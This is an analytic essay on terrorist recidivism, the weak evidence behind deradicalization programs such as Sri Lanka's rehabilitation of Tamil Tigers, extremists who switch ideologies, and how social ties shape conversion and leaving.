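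Finally, people need a group or conflict to return to. Northern Ireland's prisoners were released under a peace agreement, and few returned to violence. This fits the exception in the memoirs, where return was less common after a whole group had disarmed. In Jerusalem, however, the conflict never stopped, and Belgian jihadists had a new war to join in Syria. In the count of 557 Belgian jihadists, 24 of the 27 known or suspected of returning to terrorism had at least one offense linked to that war. Some were over 45 when they returned, and might well have stayed at home if the war had never started.

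### Who goes back?

In the memoirs, people were more likely to return to terrorism if they still held radical beliefs or had ties to others involved in it. Older people and those from middle-class or upper-class families were less likely to return. Marriage, children and a job generally did not lower the risk, at least in the short term.

The result about marriage and work is surprising, because both seem to help ordinary criminals stay out of trouble. But Altier and colleagues compared people with similar beliefs and similar ties to terrorists. This comparison leaves out any benefit marriage has by cutting those ties, for example when a man marries, moves away and stops seeing his old comrades. Marriage could also do harm if the spouse belongs to the movement. In Jerusalem, people imprisoned for terrorism for the first time were more likely to reoffend if they were married. Hasisi and colleagues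 suggest this may reflect payments by the Palestinian Authority to prisoners and their families.

In Jerusalem too, prisoners who were older at release reoffended less, and members of terrorist organizations reoffended more. Among repeat offenders, earlier imprisonment for terrorism raised the risk of another terrorism offense, while earlier imprisonment for ordinary crime lowered it. This suggests that habitual criminals who get involved in terrorism are less attached to it than people whose only crimes are terrorism.

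Vande Velde and Mine found almost the reverse for criminal records, but they looked at new offenses of every kind because ten terrorist recidivists were too few to analyze. People with one to four earlier convictions reoffended at 3.6 times the rate of people with none. Those with more than ten reoffended at about 21 times the rate, though this figure is very imprecise. Men reoffended at about 2.5 times the rate of women. About half of the first new offenses were traffic offenses, so these results may reflect who commits traffic offenses more than who returns to terrorism.

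Leaders of terrorist groups seemed less likely to reoffend than people who had only given material help. Prison is again the likely explanation, because 69% of the leaders had sentences of more than five years. Leaders don't seem to find it easier to leave. Altier (2021), in a presentation also called *Returning to the Fight*, reports that leaders and violent members found it harder to leave than people in support roles did, because they had given up more for the group or had fewer alternatives.

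Even a good test would flag mostly people who never return to terrorism. A test that correctly flagged 80% of future returners and correctly cleared 80% of everyone else would be impressive for predicting human behavior. If 25 of 1,000 released prisoners were going to return, it would flag 20 of them, along with 195 of the other 975. Fewer than one in ten of the people it flagged would return. Officials who watched all 215 would be watching most of the future returners, but if they kept all 215 in prison, they would be holding 195 people who would not have returned to terrorism.

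### What a low rate says about belief

Low rates of return are good evidence against the idea that nearly everyone convicted of terrorism is a committed believer who will act again at the first opportunity. They are much weaker evidence of how many still believe, because a group with few believers can have the same rate as a group with many, as in the earlier example of two groups of prisoners.

The memoirs suggest that people often leave for reasons other than deradicalization, which Altier found played a "large role" in only 16% of departures. More often, people had lost faith in the group's strategy or leaders, had burned out, or couldn't stand living in hiding. A man who leaves because his commander is incompetent may still think the cause is worth killing for. He may also return under a better commander, since people who kept their radical beliefs were more likely to return.

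Others may have had few extremist beliefs to begin with. In *The London Bridge knife attacker was a bad risk for release*, Altier and her co-authors say that some of the people they interviewed had only pretended to believe, because they wanted friends, money, excitement or notoriety. Such a person could stay out of terrorism for twenty years without any change in his values.

In Northern Ireland, former prisoners could keep their political goals, because the peace agreement didn't require republicans to stop wanting a united Ireland or unionists to accept one. Most of the former prisoners gave up violence, but the records can't show whether they had come to think it was wrong or only that it was no longer needed.

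## Do deradicalization programs change beliefs or only behavior?

Nobody has convincingly shown that deradicalization programs change either beliefs or behavior. The best evidence comes from Sri Lanka, where detained Tamil Tigers reported less support for violence after a year of rehabilitation, but they gave those answers in custody. Changes in behavior are even harder to show, because so few convicted terrorists return to terrorism that a study would need thousands of participants to detect a program's effect.

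### What the programs do

In Saudi Arabia and Singapore, Muslim clerics debate with detained militants. They argue that the Qur'an forbids violence against civilians and that jihad is mainly an inner struggle to be good. The theory is that a man who kills because he thinks God permits it will stop if he learns that God doesn't. The programs use clerics because he has to hear this from someone whose religious knowledge he respects. Militant propaganda can persuade even people whose job is to oppose it. An article from the Association for Psychological Science describes a counterterrorism worker in Singapore who analyzed al-Qaeda's videos, often found them convincing, and went to the clerics at her center to counter their effect.

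The Saudi program also involves detainees' families and offers job training, counseling and sometimes money. Kruglanski and colleagues (2014), in *Processes of Radicalization and Deradicalization*, call theological debate "explicit" deradicalization because it confronts the ideology, and family and vocational work "implicit" because it doesn't. A father who starts thinking about his children again has a reason to stay out of prison, even if theological debate hasn't changed his beliefs.

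Sri Lanka's program for the Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate Tamil state until the army defeated them in 2009, relied more on the implicit approach. According to Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work*, detainees could study anything from mathematics to motor mechanics. They also received counseling and were mentored by successful Tamils, including businesspeople, athletes and film stars. The theory is that people support violence partly because fighting for a cause makes them feel they matter. If they can get that feeling from a trade or a family, they should need the cause less.

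In Sweden and Germany, Exit programs help people leave neo-Nazi and other far-right groups. Participants come forward themselves, so most already have doubts. The programs assume that doubts are often not enough, because a person who leaves may also need new friends, a job and protection from old comrades. Exit Sweden employs former extremists as coaches, partly because participants may trust them more than they would a social worker. *The role of (dis)trust in disengagement and deradicalisation* (Morrison, Silke and colleagues, 2021), a review, lends some support to this, finding that offers of a way out work better when they come from someone the person trusts. Germany's EXIT-Deutschland also expects participants to examine the ideology they are leaving.

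British prisons use the Healthy Identity Intervention, in which staff talk with a prisoner, usually one to one, about what he got from an extremist cause and how else he might get it. They want him to become less willing to commit crimes for the cause, even if he keeps some of the beliefs behind it. After release, probation officers can require people to join a second program that includes mentoring, and Usman Khan went through both programs.

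### The Tamil Tigers

About 12,200 former Tamil Tigers have gone through Sri Lanka's deradicalization program, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Combatting Violent Extremism and Terrorism in Asia and Europe*. David Webber, Arie Kruglanski and colleagues evaluated it in a 2018 paper, *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists*, which researchers still cite as the strongest evidence that such a program can work.

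Researchers compared 490 detainees who received the full program with 111 who received only parts of it. *Evaluating Terrorist and Extremist Reintegration Programming* (McBride, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) reports that the detainees answered the same questions at the start, middle and end of one year. According to Pacific Standard, five questions measured support for violent extremism and eleven measured shame, humiliation and feelings of insignificance. Support for violence fell more over the year among detainees in the full program than among the others.

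A second survey compared 179 released former Tigers, all of whom had completed the program, with 144 Tamils from similar communities who had never belonged to the group. The former Tigers were less extreme. Most had lost touch with other former fighters, but those who had stayed in touch were more extreme than those who hadn't.

McBride and colleagues ask whether the program deserves the credit, since the Tigers had already lost the war. Defeat may explain much of the fall in support for violence, but it can't easily explain why support fell further among detainees in the full program than among those in the partial one, because both groups had lost the same war.

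A bigger problem is that the two groups may have differed from the start. An earlier evaluation of the Sri Lankan program compared 1,906 detainees in the full program with 152 who received very little of it. The 152 were slightly older and less educated, and the army considered them a higher risk because they had been more active in the Tigers. If the 111 detainees in the later study were similar, they might have changed less than the others whichever program they received.

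Many of the people in the full program may not have been very committed to begin with. Ilankai Tamil Sangam's *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka’s Post-war ‘Rehabilitation’ Program*, an article on a Tamil advocacy site, says that officials in the postwar internment camps told people to identify themselves if they had spent "even a day" with the Tigers. Some had belonged for only a few days, or had joined because the Tigers forced them to. By the government's count, only 1,351 of the roughly 12,000 detainees had been leaders or heavily involved in fighting. A teenager whom the Tigers drafted in the last month of the war would have had little ideology for the program to change.

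Detainees also had strong reasons to give the answers the authorities wanted. The same article says that staff were present during the surveys, that nobody had clearly told detainees what they had to do to be released, and that United Nations investigators had named eight rehabilitation centers where torture or sexual violence took place. It adds that some of the paper's co-authors had worked with the program, though the paper described the researchers as unaffiliated with the government. The site opposes the government, but much of its argument relies on the UN report. Detainees in the full program spent more time with staff than the others did, so if they were afraid, they might also have learned better what staff wanted to hear.

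Fear could explain the results after release too. Former fighters reported more moderate views than neighbors who had never fought, though we might expect even a perfect program to make them only about as moderate. Many former detainees had to report regularly to the authorities and received unannounced home visits, so they had more reason than their neighbors to deny supporting violence. It's also possible that the mentors were very persuasive, or that fighting had put people off war. The survey took place only once, so it can't show how much anyone had changed.

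Some former detainees speak well of the program. Sapan News' *What has a little known post war rehabilitation programme for former combatants* (2026) describes Kopiga, a former Tiger who learned first aid and studied for her school-leaving exams at an air force camp near Colombo. She says the program changed her attitude towards civilians and helped her find a decent job. She said this more than fifteen years after leaving, when she presumably had less to fear.

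The study is therefore reasonable evidence that detainees in the full program came to express less support for violence, but weak evidence that the program changed their beliefs. Also, the questions were about violence, so a detainee could have stopped supporting it entirely and still wanted a separate Tamil state.

### How many participants would a program need?

Organizers often defend a program by pointing out that few of its graduates return to terrorism. But few convicted terrorists do so anyway.

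Suppose 3% of convicted terrorists return to terrorism without any program. If a program with 100 graduates had no effect, three of them would return on average. By luck alone, one or none would return about 19% of the time, and the director could then report that at least 99% of graduates had stayed out of terrorism.

To find out whether a program halves the rate, from 3% to 1.5%, researchers would need to compare graduates with similar people who didn't take part. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

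n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate without the program and p₂ the rate with it. The 7.85 reflects two common choices, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding a difference if there is none. With p₁ = 0.03 and p₂ = 0.015, n is about 1,530 per group, so the study would need around 3,060 people. The Belgian study of reoffending covered nearly two decades and included 407 people.

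Researchers can manage with far fewer people if they measure something more common.

| What the researchers measure | Without the program | With the program | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to terrorism | 3% | 1.5% | About 1,530 |
| Any new offense | 20% | 10% | About 200 |
| Score on an attitude questionnaire | Average | Half a standard deviation lower | About 63 |

This helps explain why Webber and colleagues measured attitudes, and why their sample was large enough. However, a detainee can fake his answers to an attitude questionnaire. A record of new offenses of any kind is harder to fake, but many of those are traffic offenses, and a program could halve those without preventing any terrorism.

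Even a study of 3,060 people couldn't show whether a program works if the two groups differed from the start. Programs that accept only volunteers, or only prisoners whom staff consider low-risk, would have low relapse rates even if they had no effect.

### What the reviews found

Several teams have searched the literature for evaluations, and all of them had to discard most of what they found.

| Review | What the reviewers found | What they kept |
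|---|---|---|
| McBride and colleagues | 271 articles on reintegrating extremists | 37 on evaluation |
| Basra (2022), *Review of Evidence* | 9,447 search results on prison programs, plus nine studies found by hand | 34 studies |
| *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs* | 11,836 studies | 17 studies |
| Morrison, Silke and colleagues, *A Systematic Review of Post-2017 Research on Disengagement and Deradicalisation* (2021) | Over 83,000 documents | 95 reports, 29 of them good enough for full analysis |

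Ten of McBride and colleagues' 37 articles discuss how to evaluate programs without reporting an evaluation. Another ten mainly analyze documents such as news stories and program websites, sometimes using information supplied by the government running the program. Only four evaluations were quantitative. Three, all in Sri Lanka, had a comparison group. The fourth examined case notes on 14 people in PRISM, a program in Australian prisons. Participants who attended more sessions showed more signs of disengaging, but prisoners who want to change may also be more likely to attend.

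Of the 34 studies Basra reviewed, four had some kind of control group and none assigned people at random. Basra still calls the Sri Lankan program the most effective in his review and says there is good evidence that it succeeded. That seems too generous, given how the researchers collected the evidence. But he also notes that the Tigers no longer existed as an armed movement, so detainees could not rejoin them, unlike jihadists in Syria and Iraq.

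Basra thinks the ideal trial, with random assignment and nobody knowing who received the treatment, is impossible in this field. Prisoners would know whether they had taken part in a program, but random assignment might be possible. A program with more volunteers than places could choose among them by lottery. If officials were unwilling to risk leaving out a dangerous prisoner, they could give him a place and hold the lottery for the rest.

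In their review, Morrison and colleagues report that many programs appear to help and that relapse appears to be uncommon. But a low relapse rate is weak evidence that the programs help, because relapse is also uncommon among people who took no program.

The review of tertiary prevention (work with people who are already extremists) comes closest to comparing programs that target belief with programs that target behavior. On average, deradicalization was harder to carry out and less effective than disengagement and social reintegration. Researchers described education, job training and social activities as successful more often than religious teaching or online arguments against extremist ideas. The reviewers reached much the same conclusions when they checked studies from 2020 to 2024. They warn that the studies have serious weaknesses.

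The two types of program also have different goals, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. A man who has a job and stays away from his old friends but still admires Osama bin Laden can count as a success in a disengagement program, while a deradicalization program might count him as a failure. So the review supports the view that belief is harder to change, but it doesn't show that arguing about belief does less to prevent violence.

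More recent research hasn't solved these problems. *Preventing Violent Extremism through Mentoring?*, a study of a program in Quebec, says there are still few clear benchmarks for good practice and that researchers rarely ask participants what they think of these programs.

### Why people leave terrorism

Many people leave terrorist groups without taking part in a program. As the terrorist memoirs showed, they leave more often because of disillusion or burnout than because they lost faith in the ideology. Fernando Reinares interviewed former members of ETA, which used violence to seek Basque independence, and they gave very different reasons for leaving. Kruglanski and colleagues quote several of these interviews.

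Former ETA members left for different reasons, and not all of them had changed their beliefs. One man read the Gospels in prison, became a Christian and repented of what he had done for ETA. Another concluded that "a handful of kill-happy morons" would never win independence. A third was nearly forty and about to get married, and felt too old to be carrying a gun. A fourth thought three years in ETA was his fair share, but said that "my way of thinking about the armed struggle hasn't changed in the least".

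Only the convert clearly deradicalized for moral reasons. The man who blamed the morons had changed his mind about what violence could achieve, but he may still have wanted independence. The last man had disengaged without deradicalizing.

People can be wrong about their own reasons for leaving, or give the reasons that suit them. A man who wants his old comrades' respect might blame the leaders and avoid saying that the cause was wrong. Someone who wants the public to forgive him has a reason to say that it was. People also often have several reasons at once. Nur, a former lieutenant in the Abu Sayyaf Group in the Philippines, disliked the group's kidnapping of civilians, but he also missed his family and his profession.

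These accounts suggest that a program could help people leave without persuading them that their ideology is wrong, by helping them get married, find work or see how badly their leaders behave. But this help may not keep them from returning, since in the memoirs, people who kept their radical beliefs were also at higher risk of going back.

### Should programs try to change beliefs?

People who think programs should change beliefs argue that an extremist who has changed only his behavior is still a risk. Hettiarachchi, in *Rehabilitation to Deradicalise Detainees*, says that rehabilitation has to go beyond disengagement, and warns that terrorist networks try to win back people who have returned to their communities. A man who quit because he was tired might listen to a recruiter once he has rested, but one who now thinks that killing civilians is wrong has a reason to refuse. The Association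 for Psychological Science article goes further, claiming that dismantling terrorists' ideological beliefs is the only way to stop the current wave of terrorism. If that means individuals never stop unless their beliefs are dismantled, it can't be right, because many of the people in the memoirs stopped without this.

The case for aiming only for disengagement is mostly practical. Belief is harder to change and harder to check, and Basra reports that there is no reliable way to tell whether a participant is hiding extremist beliefs. An evaluation of Mishal, a program in Pakistan, concluded that its religious teaching was ineffective but that reducing the risk of low-level militants returning to militancy was still worthwhile. There is also a principled objection to requiring a change of belief, since a democratic government can forbid bombing but should not make someone give up a lawful political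 goal such as Basque independence.

A program can also require too little. One evaluation of a Spanish program for ETA prisoners found that prisoners could qualify without really distancing themselves from violence, and that their meetings with victims dealt with forgiveness superficially. Some prisoners then helped deradicalize others, possibly before changing much themselves.

Participants don't seem to see changing beliefs and changing behavior as alternatives. In a study that Basra describes, 43 members of Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian jihadist group, said what they wanted from a rehabilitation program. They disliked the word "deradicalization", and 86% wanted to learn how to run a business. But 95% also thought the people running the program needed to know about religious teachings. They may have wanted a serious discussion of religion, or to avoid lectures from people who knew less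 than they did.

Some of the disagreement comes from not specifying which belief a program should change. Kruglanski and colleagues divide an ideology that justifies terrorism into three parts: a grievance, someone to blame for it, and the claim that violence is a justified and effective response. A Tamil who thinks the government mistreats his people but has concluded that violence is wrong has given up only the third part. His political goals and most of his values could stay the same. Kruglanski and colleagues would call this deradicalization, because they consider rejecting violence the core of it. A critic who thinks programs should settle for disengagement might be satisfied with the same result.

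His reason for rejecting violence still matters. Kruglanski and colleagues count both the belief that violence is wrong and the belief that it doesn't work as rejecting it, but whether violence seems to work depends on circumstances. A Tiger who gave it up because the army had crushed his movement might reconsider if a stronger movement appeared, while someone who thinks it is wrong to kill civilians would have less reason to. Programs should therefore aim for the moral belief if they can, though the man who left ETA because it couldn't win has also stopped killing people.

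The most striking attempt to change this belief took place in Egypt. After leaders of the militant Islamic Group renounced violence in 1997, they published 25 volumes urging their followers to do the same. Leaders of a second group, al-Jihad, later toured prisons to persuade its members. These leaders had an authority that government clerics lacked. Basra thinks that using former leaders can influence ordinary members, but this seems to depend on the authorities also offering prisoners concessions, so it is hard to tell how many members were convinced and how many wanted the concessions.

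### Compulsory or voluntary?

Sri Lanka's program was officially voluntary for many detainees, but in practice they had little choice. *Recuperation* (Thuppahi's Blog, 2025) reports that researcher Ambika Satkunanathan found the authorities had coerced many people into signing statements of "voluntary surrender", often after taking them from camps by force. None of the twelve detainees researchers interviewed in 2012 knew they had any choice about being in rehabilitation.

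PRISM, a deradicalization program for prisoners in Australia, is voluntary. Adrian Cherney, who evaluated it, found that voluntary participation made prisoners more willing to say what they thought, which staff considered vital. But it made recruitment harder, because prisoners suspected the staff's motives and worried that what they said might be used against them in court. Offering parole to people who join would probably attract more of them, but it would also give them a reason to hide what they believe.

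A compulsory program can reach people who would never volunteer, and they may be the most dangerous. A voluntary program is likely to look more successful, because many of its participants already want to leave. Exit counselors have the same advantage over deprogrammers. Basra found no evidence on whether compulsory or voluntary programs work better.

Governments could require job training but keep discussions of belief voluntary. Pretending would matter less in job training, since a prisoner who takes a mechanics course only to please the guards still learns to repair engines.

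## Do people who switch ideologies keep the same temperament?

Some people seem to hold a new ideology in the same way they held the old one. A communist who becomes a fascist may be as certain as before, hate his opponents as much and still give every evening to the cause. Nobody seems to have measured the temperament of such people before and after they switched, so the evidence comes from biographies and from studies of people who never switched.

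Adults' traits change slowly, and even religious conversion barely shifts them, so almost anyone who changes ideology should keep roughly the same temperament. The more interesting claim is that people who switch are unusually certain, hostile or in need of a cause, and that they stay that way in the new movement. These qualities don't have to go together. Someone may be sure he is right without hating people who disagree, or need a cause without being sure of it.

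### Hoffer, Eysenck and Rokeach

*The True Believer* (1951), by the San Francisco dockworker Eric Hoffer, makes the best-known case that people who switch ideologies keep the same temperament. Hoffer thought that mass movements attract frustrated people who want to escape from themselves, and that having a cause matters more to them than which cause it is. In his view, it is easier to turn a fanatical communist into a fascist or a devout Catholic than into a moderate liberal. Hoffer had read widely but collected no data, and he admitted that the book contained half-truths. Part of his evidence was a remark attributed to Hitler that communists made good Nazis. The remark comes from a book of supposed conversations with Hitler that many historians distrust.

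The psychologist Hans Eysenck tried to measure something similar. In *The Psychology of Politics* (1954), he added a scale from tender-minded to tough-minded to the usual left-right scale, and reported that British Communists and fascists were both tough-minded. Critics replied that people could score as tough-minded either by rejecting religion or by approving of harsh treatment of others. If Communists mostly did the former and fascists the latter, the two groups would have similar scores despite very different outlooks. Critics also disputed whether his figures showed that Communists were especially tough-minded.

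One of those critics, Milton Rokeach, wanted a questionnaire that would detect dogmatism whatever a person was dogmatic about. For *The Open and Closed Mind* (1960), he asked people whether they agreed with statements such as the claim that probably only one of the world's philosophies is correct. Communist students had the highest average score of the English political groups he compared, but there were only 13 of them. Agreeing always counted as dogmatic, so people who tend to agree with any statement also scored high.

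Recent research gives some support to Rokeach's idea that people on opposite sides can be equally dogmatic. Karim and Saroglou report in *I am agnostic, not atheist* that, in their earlier research in Belgium, people who identified strongly as atheists tended to be more dogmatic, while those who identified strongly as agnostics did not. But even if two groups with opposite beliefs are alike, a person who moves from one to the other may still change.

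### Lawyers, writers and a teenage punk

Horst Mahler is often cited as someone who switched ideologies but kept the same temperament. As a lawyer, he defended the militants Andreas Baader and Gudrun Ensslin in 1969, then founded the Red Army Faction with them. This left-wing group killed 34 people, according to AP's *Horst Mahler, a German Holocaust denier who was once a far-left militant* (2025). In 2000 he announced that he had joined the far-right National Democratic Party, and courts later convicted him of Holocaust denial.

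Mahler seems always to have needed an enemy, but he may also have kept some of his beliefs. Fischer argues in the dissertation *Horst Mahler* that antisemitism, anti-Americanism and a refusal to feel guilty about the Holocaust run through Mahler's whole career. Kühne writes in *From a 1960s ‘left terrorist’ to a neo-Nazi*, a letter to a socialist magazine, that Mahler had belonged to a far-right students' club. If so, his move to neo-Nazism may partly have been a return to earlier views. But he also once represented a Nazi hunter, according to JTA's *Horst Mahler, one of Germany’s most prominent neo-Nazis, is dead at 89*, which doesn't fit Fischer's account.

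An explanation based on a fixed temperament also has to account for the years between Mahler's two extremes. According to *From one extreme to another* (Kundnani, 2003), he left prison in 1980 and resumed his legal practice seven years later with the help of Gerhard Schröder, the future chancellor. He didn't join the far-right party until 2000, though he may have held far-right views for some of the years before that.

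Of the six writers who describe their disillusion with communism in *The God That Failed* (1949), Arthur Koestler fits Hoffer's description best. After leaving the party, he campaigned hard against communism and later against the death penalty. Stephen Spender, by contrast, had been a member for only a few weeks, and André Gide and Louis Fischer had sympathized without joining.

Isaac Deutscher, a Marxist whom the Polish Communist Party had expelled, complained in a review of the book that ex-communists still saw the world in black and white and had only swapped the colors. His description fits Koestler better than Spender, and Deutscher had his own reasons to dislike people who turned against the left. Americans who abandoned the left also did so in different ways. According to New York Journal of Books' *Exit Right*, the writers Norman Podhoretz, David Horowitz and Christopher Hitchens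 alienated close friends as they moved right, whereas Ronald Reagan moved gradually and with less confrontation.

In other cases it's doubtful that the person had firm beliefs to begin with. Beate Zschäpe belonged to the National Socialist Underground, a German neo-Nazi cell that murdered ten people. In *From Traitor to Zealot*, Koehler (2021) writes that as a teenager Zschäpe belonged to a left-wing punk group and took part in an attack on a youth club known for its neo-Nazi skinheads. At 16 she fell in love with Uwe Mundlos, a future member of the cell, and by 1992 she had joined the local neo-Nazis. Koehler thinks that both wanted company, adventure and rebellion, and that neither was ever a fully convinced leftist. Zschäpe may have carried over a taste for excitement rather than ideological certainty.

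### Koehler's side-switchers

Daniel Koehler has done the most research on extremists who join a movement hostile to their old one. He started with four well-known German cases, and his paper *Switching Sides* (Koehler, 2020) argues that a wish for higher status largely explains them. He had expected such people to be extremely rare but kept finding more, and his book portrays about two dozen.

Koehler searched for interviews, articles, court statements and autobiographies in which people described changing sides. He doesn't claim his cases are representative, and he warns that someone still active in a new group has good reason to speak badly of the old one. Most of his cases followed one of three routes.

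| Route | Motives that recur in the accounts |
|---|---|
| Far left to far right | Antisemitism, feelings of betrayal, lost status, personal conflicts, opposition to the establishment or democracy |
| Far right to far left | Disillusion, toxic relationships with other members, guilt, anti-imperialism |
| Far right or far left to Islamist extremism | Fascination with violence and hypermasculinity, a wish for a stronger group identity |

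Some of these motives, particularly the fascination with violence, could reflect a lasting temperament. Guilt is harder to explain this way. Koehler describes former right-wing extremists who helped left-wing groups fight the far right because they were ashamed of what they had done. They may have been as combative as before, but they had changed their minds about something important.

Most of the switchers still wanted to oppose the mainstream or an enemy they already had, and Koehler considers this the main reason they didn't leave extremism altogether. This is close to Hoffer's view. But the switchers also kept particular beliefs, such as antisemitism or nationalism, which made it easier to join another movement that shared them. Gartenstein-Ross makes a similar argument in *Fluidity of the Fringes* about people who move from neo-Nazism to militant Islamism, which share some enemies.

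A belief that someone keeps can lead them to switch ideologies. If his memoirs are right, Herbert Crüger moved from Nazism to communism partly because he still opposed capitalism and the Nazis no longer served that belief. He joined the Hitler Youth in 1931 because, he later wrote, he wanted social justice, a national revolution and an end to capitalism. When the Nazis quarreled over how seriously to take anti-capitalism, he followed a faction that took it seriously. He began debating with communists and reading their books, and eventually joined their party.

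Temperament also can't easily explain why people move in some directions much more than others. Koehler found almost nobody who had left an Islamist group for another form of extremism. He also found that the far right was much more open to former enemies than were the groups those people had left. A hostile and dogmatic person may want a new cause, but can only join a group that will accept him.

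Switching may also make people more zealous. Their new comrades used to be their enemies and may suspect them of spying, so they have to prove that they can be trusted. Koehler suggests that this can push them into more extreme behavior. Jacques Doriot was a leading French Communist until the party expelled him in 1934. Two years later he founded a fascist party, and he later helped recruit Frenchmen to fight for Nazi Germany. His zeal as a fascist could have come from a lasting temperament or from a greater need to prove himself after switching.

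### Are people at both extremes more rigid?

The psychologist Leor Zmigrod and her colleagues try to measure rigid thinking with tasks that have nothing to do with politics. In one, people have to work out the rule for sorting cards, such as matching the colors, and the rule then changes without warning. Inflexible people keep using the old rule after it has stopped working. For *The Partisan Mind* (2020), Zmigrod, Rentfrow and Robbins gave this task and two others to more than 700 Americans. On average, people strongly attached to either party were less flexible than people with a weaker attachment. But someone strongly attached to a party may still hold moderate views.

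Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018) asked people to judge which of two patches contained more dots and to say how confident they were. People with radical political views, on both the left and the right, were about as good at the task as everyone else, but worse at telling when they had made a mistake. The researchers found this in 381 people and again in another 417.

Effects in this field tend to be small. For example, a correlation of .15 between rigidity and extremity would account for only about 2% of the differences in extremity between people, so many extremists would think flexibly and many rigid people would hold moderate views.

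The left and the right may not be equally rigid either. Costello, Bowes and colleagues (2023) combined 329 samples, totaling 187,612 people, to test the older idea that conservatives are more rigid. Socially conservative people tended to be more rigid, but the link between rigidity and economic conservatism was small and inconsistent. They concluded that earlier research had exaggerated the connection between conservatism and rigidity, partly because some questionnaires meant to measure rigidity also asked about political opinions. So whether extremists on the two sides look alike depends a good deal on which opinions and which kind of rigidity researchers measure.

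Some newer research suggests that extremists also resemble each other emotionally. De Bruin and FeldmanHall (2025) scanned the brains of 44 Americans watching a political debate and found that people with extreme views responded similarly even when they were on opposite sides. PsyPost's *Did scientists just confirm the horseshoe theory of politics?* describes a French study in which people at both extremes were more involved in protest, and anger seemed to play a central role. Anger is easier to connect with Hoffer's fanatics than slow card-sorting is. But someone can be angry because of what they believe, and might calm down if they stopped believing it.

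In *The Ideological Brain* (2025), Zmigrod argues that rigid people are drawn to rigid ideologies and that living by such an ideology also makes people more rigid. Both could be true, but studies that test people only once can't show how much each contributes, or whether people who leave become more flexible again.

### How many leavers join another extreme movement?

Nobody seems to know what share of people who leave an extreme movement join another one. The closest figure comes from an American database of 2,226 extremists active between 1948 and 2019. Koehler reports that researchers had found evidence that 65 of them (2.9%) were previously attached to a different ideology or movement.

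That percentage is based on everyone in the database, including people who never left their first movement. To find the share of leavers who switch, researchers would have to follow a group of people who had left. Some of the 65 may have had an earlier commitment that wasn't extreme, and others in the database may have had an earlier ideology that never came up in court or in the news.

Switching between similar groups may be much more common. In *Why Jihadis Switch*, Chernov Hwang (2025) studied members of 11 Islamist groups in Indonesia and attributed their moves to social ties, ideological affinity and opportunity. Their cases are poor evidence about temperament, because members could change groups without changing much of what they believed.

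Published cases make switching look common because few people write about someone who leaves an extreme movement for an ordinary life. Suppose that 1,000 people leave extreme movements and 20 of them join an opposing one. If journalists and historians write about half of the 20 switchers but only 1% of the other 980, they will describe about ten people of each kind. Their readers might conclude that half of all leavers switch, when only 2% do. Famous switchers are also likely to be unusually zealous, because biographers seldom write about people who do little for the movement they join.

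Yet even 2% could be a high rate. If only one adult in 10,000 joined an extreme movement over the same period, leavers would be 200 times as likely to join one as other people. Hoffer would then be right that fanatics are unusually prone to take up another fanatical cause, though wrong that they usually do. These numbers are invented, and a high rate could have causes other than temperament, such as unemployment or a criminal record that makes ordinary life difficult.

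Support for Hoffer's claim also depends on what counts as another cause. Some former cult members became deprogrammers, and some former white supremacists work for groups that help others leave. If this counts as the same need for a cause, Hoffer's claim looks much stronger but becomes hard to refute, because most people care strongly about something. A fairer test would be whether leavers take up causes more often, or more intensely, than similar people who never belonged to an extreme movement.

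### Selection or survival?

Temperament could matter in two ways. Rigid people may be more likely to join extreme movements (selection), and people may stay just as rigid when they switch ideologies (survival). Either can be true without the other. A movement might recruit ordinary teenagers and make them dogmatic, and they might then take that dogmatism into the next movement. Or it might attract dogmatic people who become less so after learning they were wrong about things they had been certain of.

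Researchers could separate these possibilities by measuring people before they joined anything, while they belonged to the first movement, and after they joined the second.

| Rigidity before joining | In the first movement | In the second movement | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Selection and survival |
| High | High | Ordinary | Selection without survival |
| Ordinary | High | High | The first movement made people rigid, and they stayed rigid |
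| Ordinary | High | Ordinary | Neither selection nor survival |

The card-sorting and dot studies tested people at only one point in time, so any of these patterns could have produced their results. Biographies cover all three periods, but biographers usually know how the subject's life turned out when they describe his or her youth.

Researchers would also need to follow people who left extremism altogether. The University of Oslo's *Extremist side-switching as failed de-radicalization* suggests that people who switch sides keep an extreme style of thinking, such as seeing everything in black and white, while people who deradicalize lose it. If so, programs might do better to teach people to weigh conflicting views than to attack one ideology. But this is only a hypothesis, and if leavers turned out to be as rigid as switchers, something other than rigidity would have to explain why some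 extremists switch sides and others leave.

Some of the missing measurements may already exist, because Sweden gave most young men psychological assessments before military service for decades. Researchers could link those records to later convictions for extremist crimes to see whether the offenders were already unusual at eighteen. However, the assessments weren't designed to measure dogmatism, and researchers would still have to test the same men again after they left extremism.

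## How much does lasting change depend on the people around someone?

People who change religion or ideology usually start spending time with different people too. New members make friends in the group, and people who leave often lose most of their friends. The best evidence suggests that surroundings strongly affect whether people return to crime or drugs. Evidence about deeper commitments is more limited and mostly concerns political attitudes.

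### How friends bring people in

In the early 1960s two graduate students, John Lofland and Rodney Stark, watched a small religious group on the American West Coast try to win converts. Its members expected God to restore the world to the condition of Eden by 1967. Stark later identified them in *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History* as the first American members of the Unification Church.

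By mid-1963 the group had 21 converts. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) draws on full information about 15 of them. All 15 had been under strain, tended to see their problems in religious terms, and were already looking for a faith. They met the group at a turning point, such as failing at college or moving to a new town. They then grew close to a member, and had no outside friend or relative close enough to hold them back. Those who devoted their lives to the group also had daily contact with other members.

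Affection often came before belief. The group's missionary, whom the study calls Miss Lee, had joined in Korea before she could accept the message intellectually. She lived in the founder's house because she enjoyed his company, and eventually decided he was right. Her first five American converts professed belief for many months, but they didn't commit fully until she moved in with some of them, which put her a few dozen yards from the others. Lofland and Stark concluded that conversion meant "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

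Ties to people outside the group could also pull someone away from it. A newly married student was drawn to the group, but his wife was embarrassed by it. One night he tearfully announced that he was finished with the group, though he still thought its message was probably true. He lost the last of his belief only months later.

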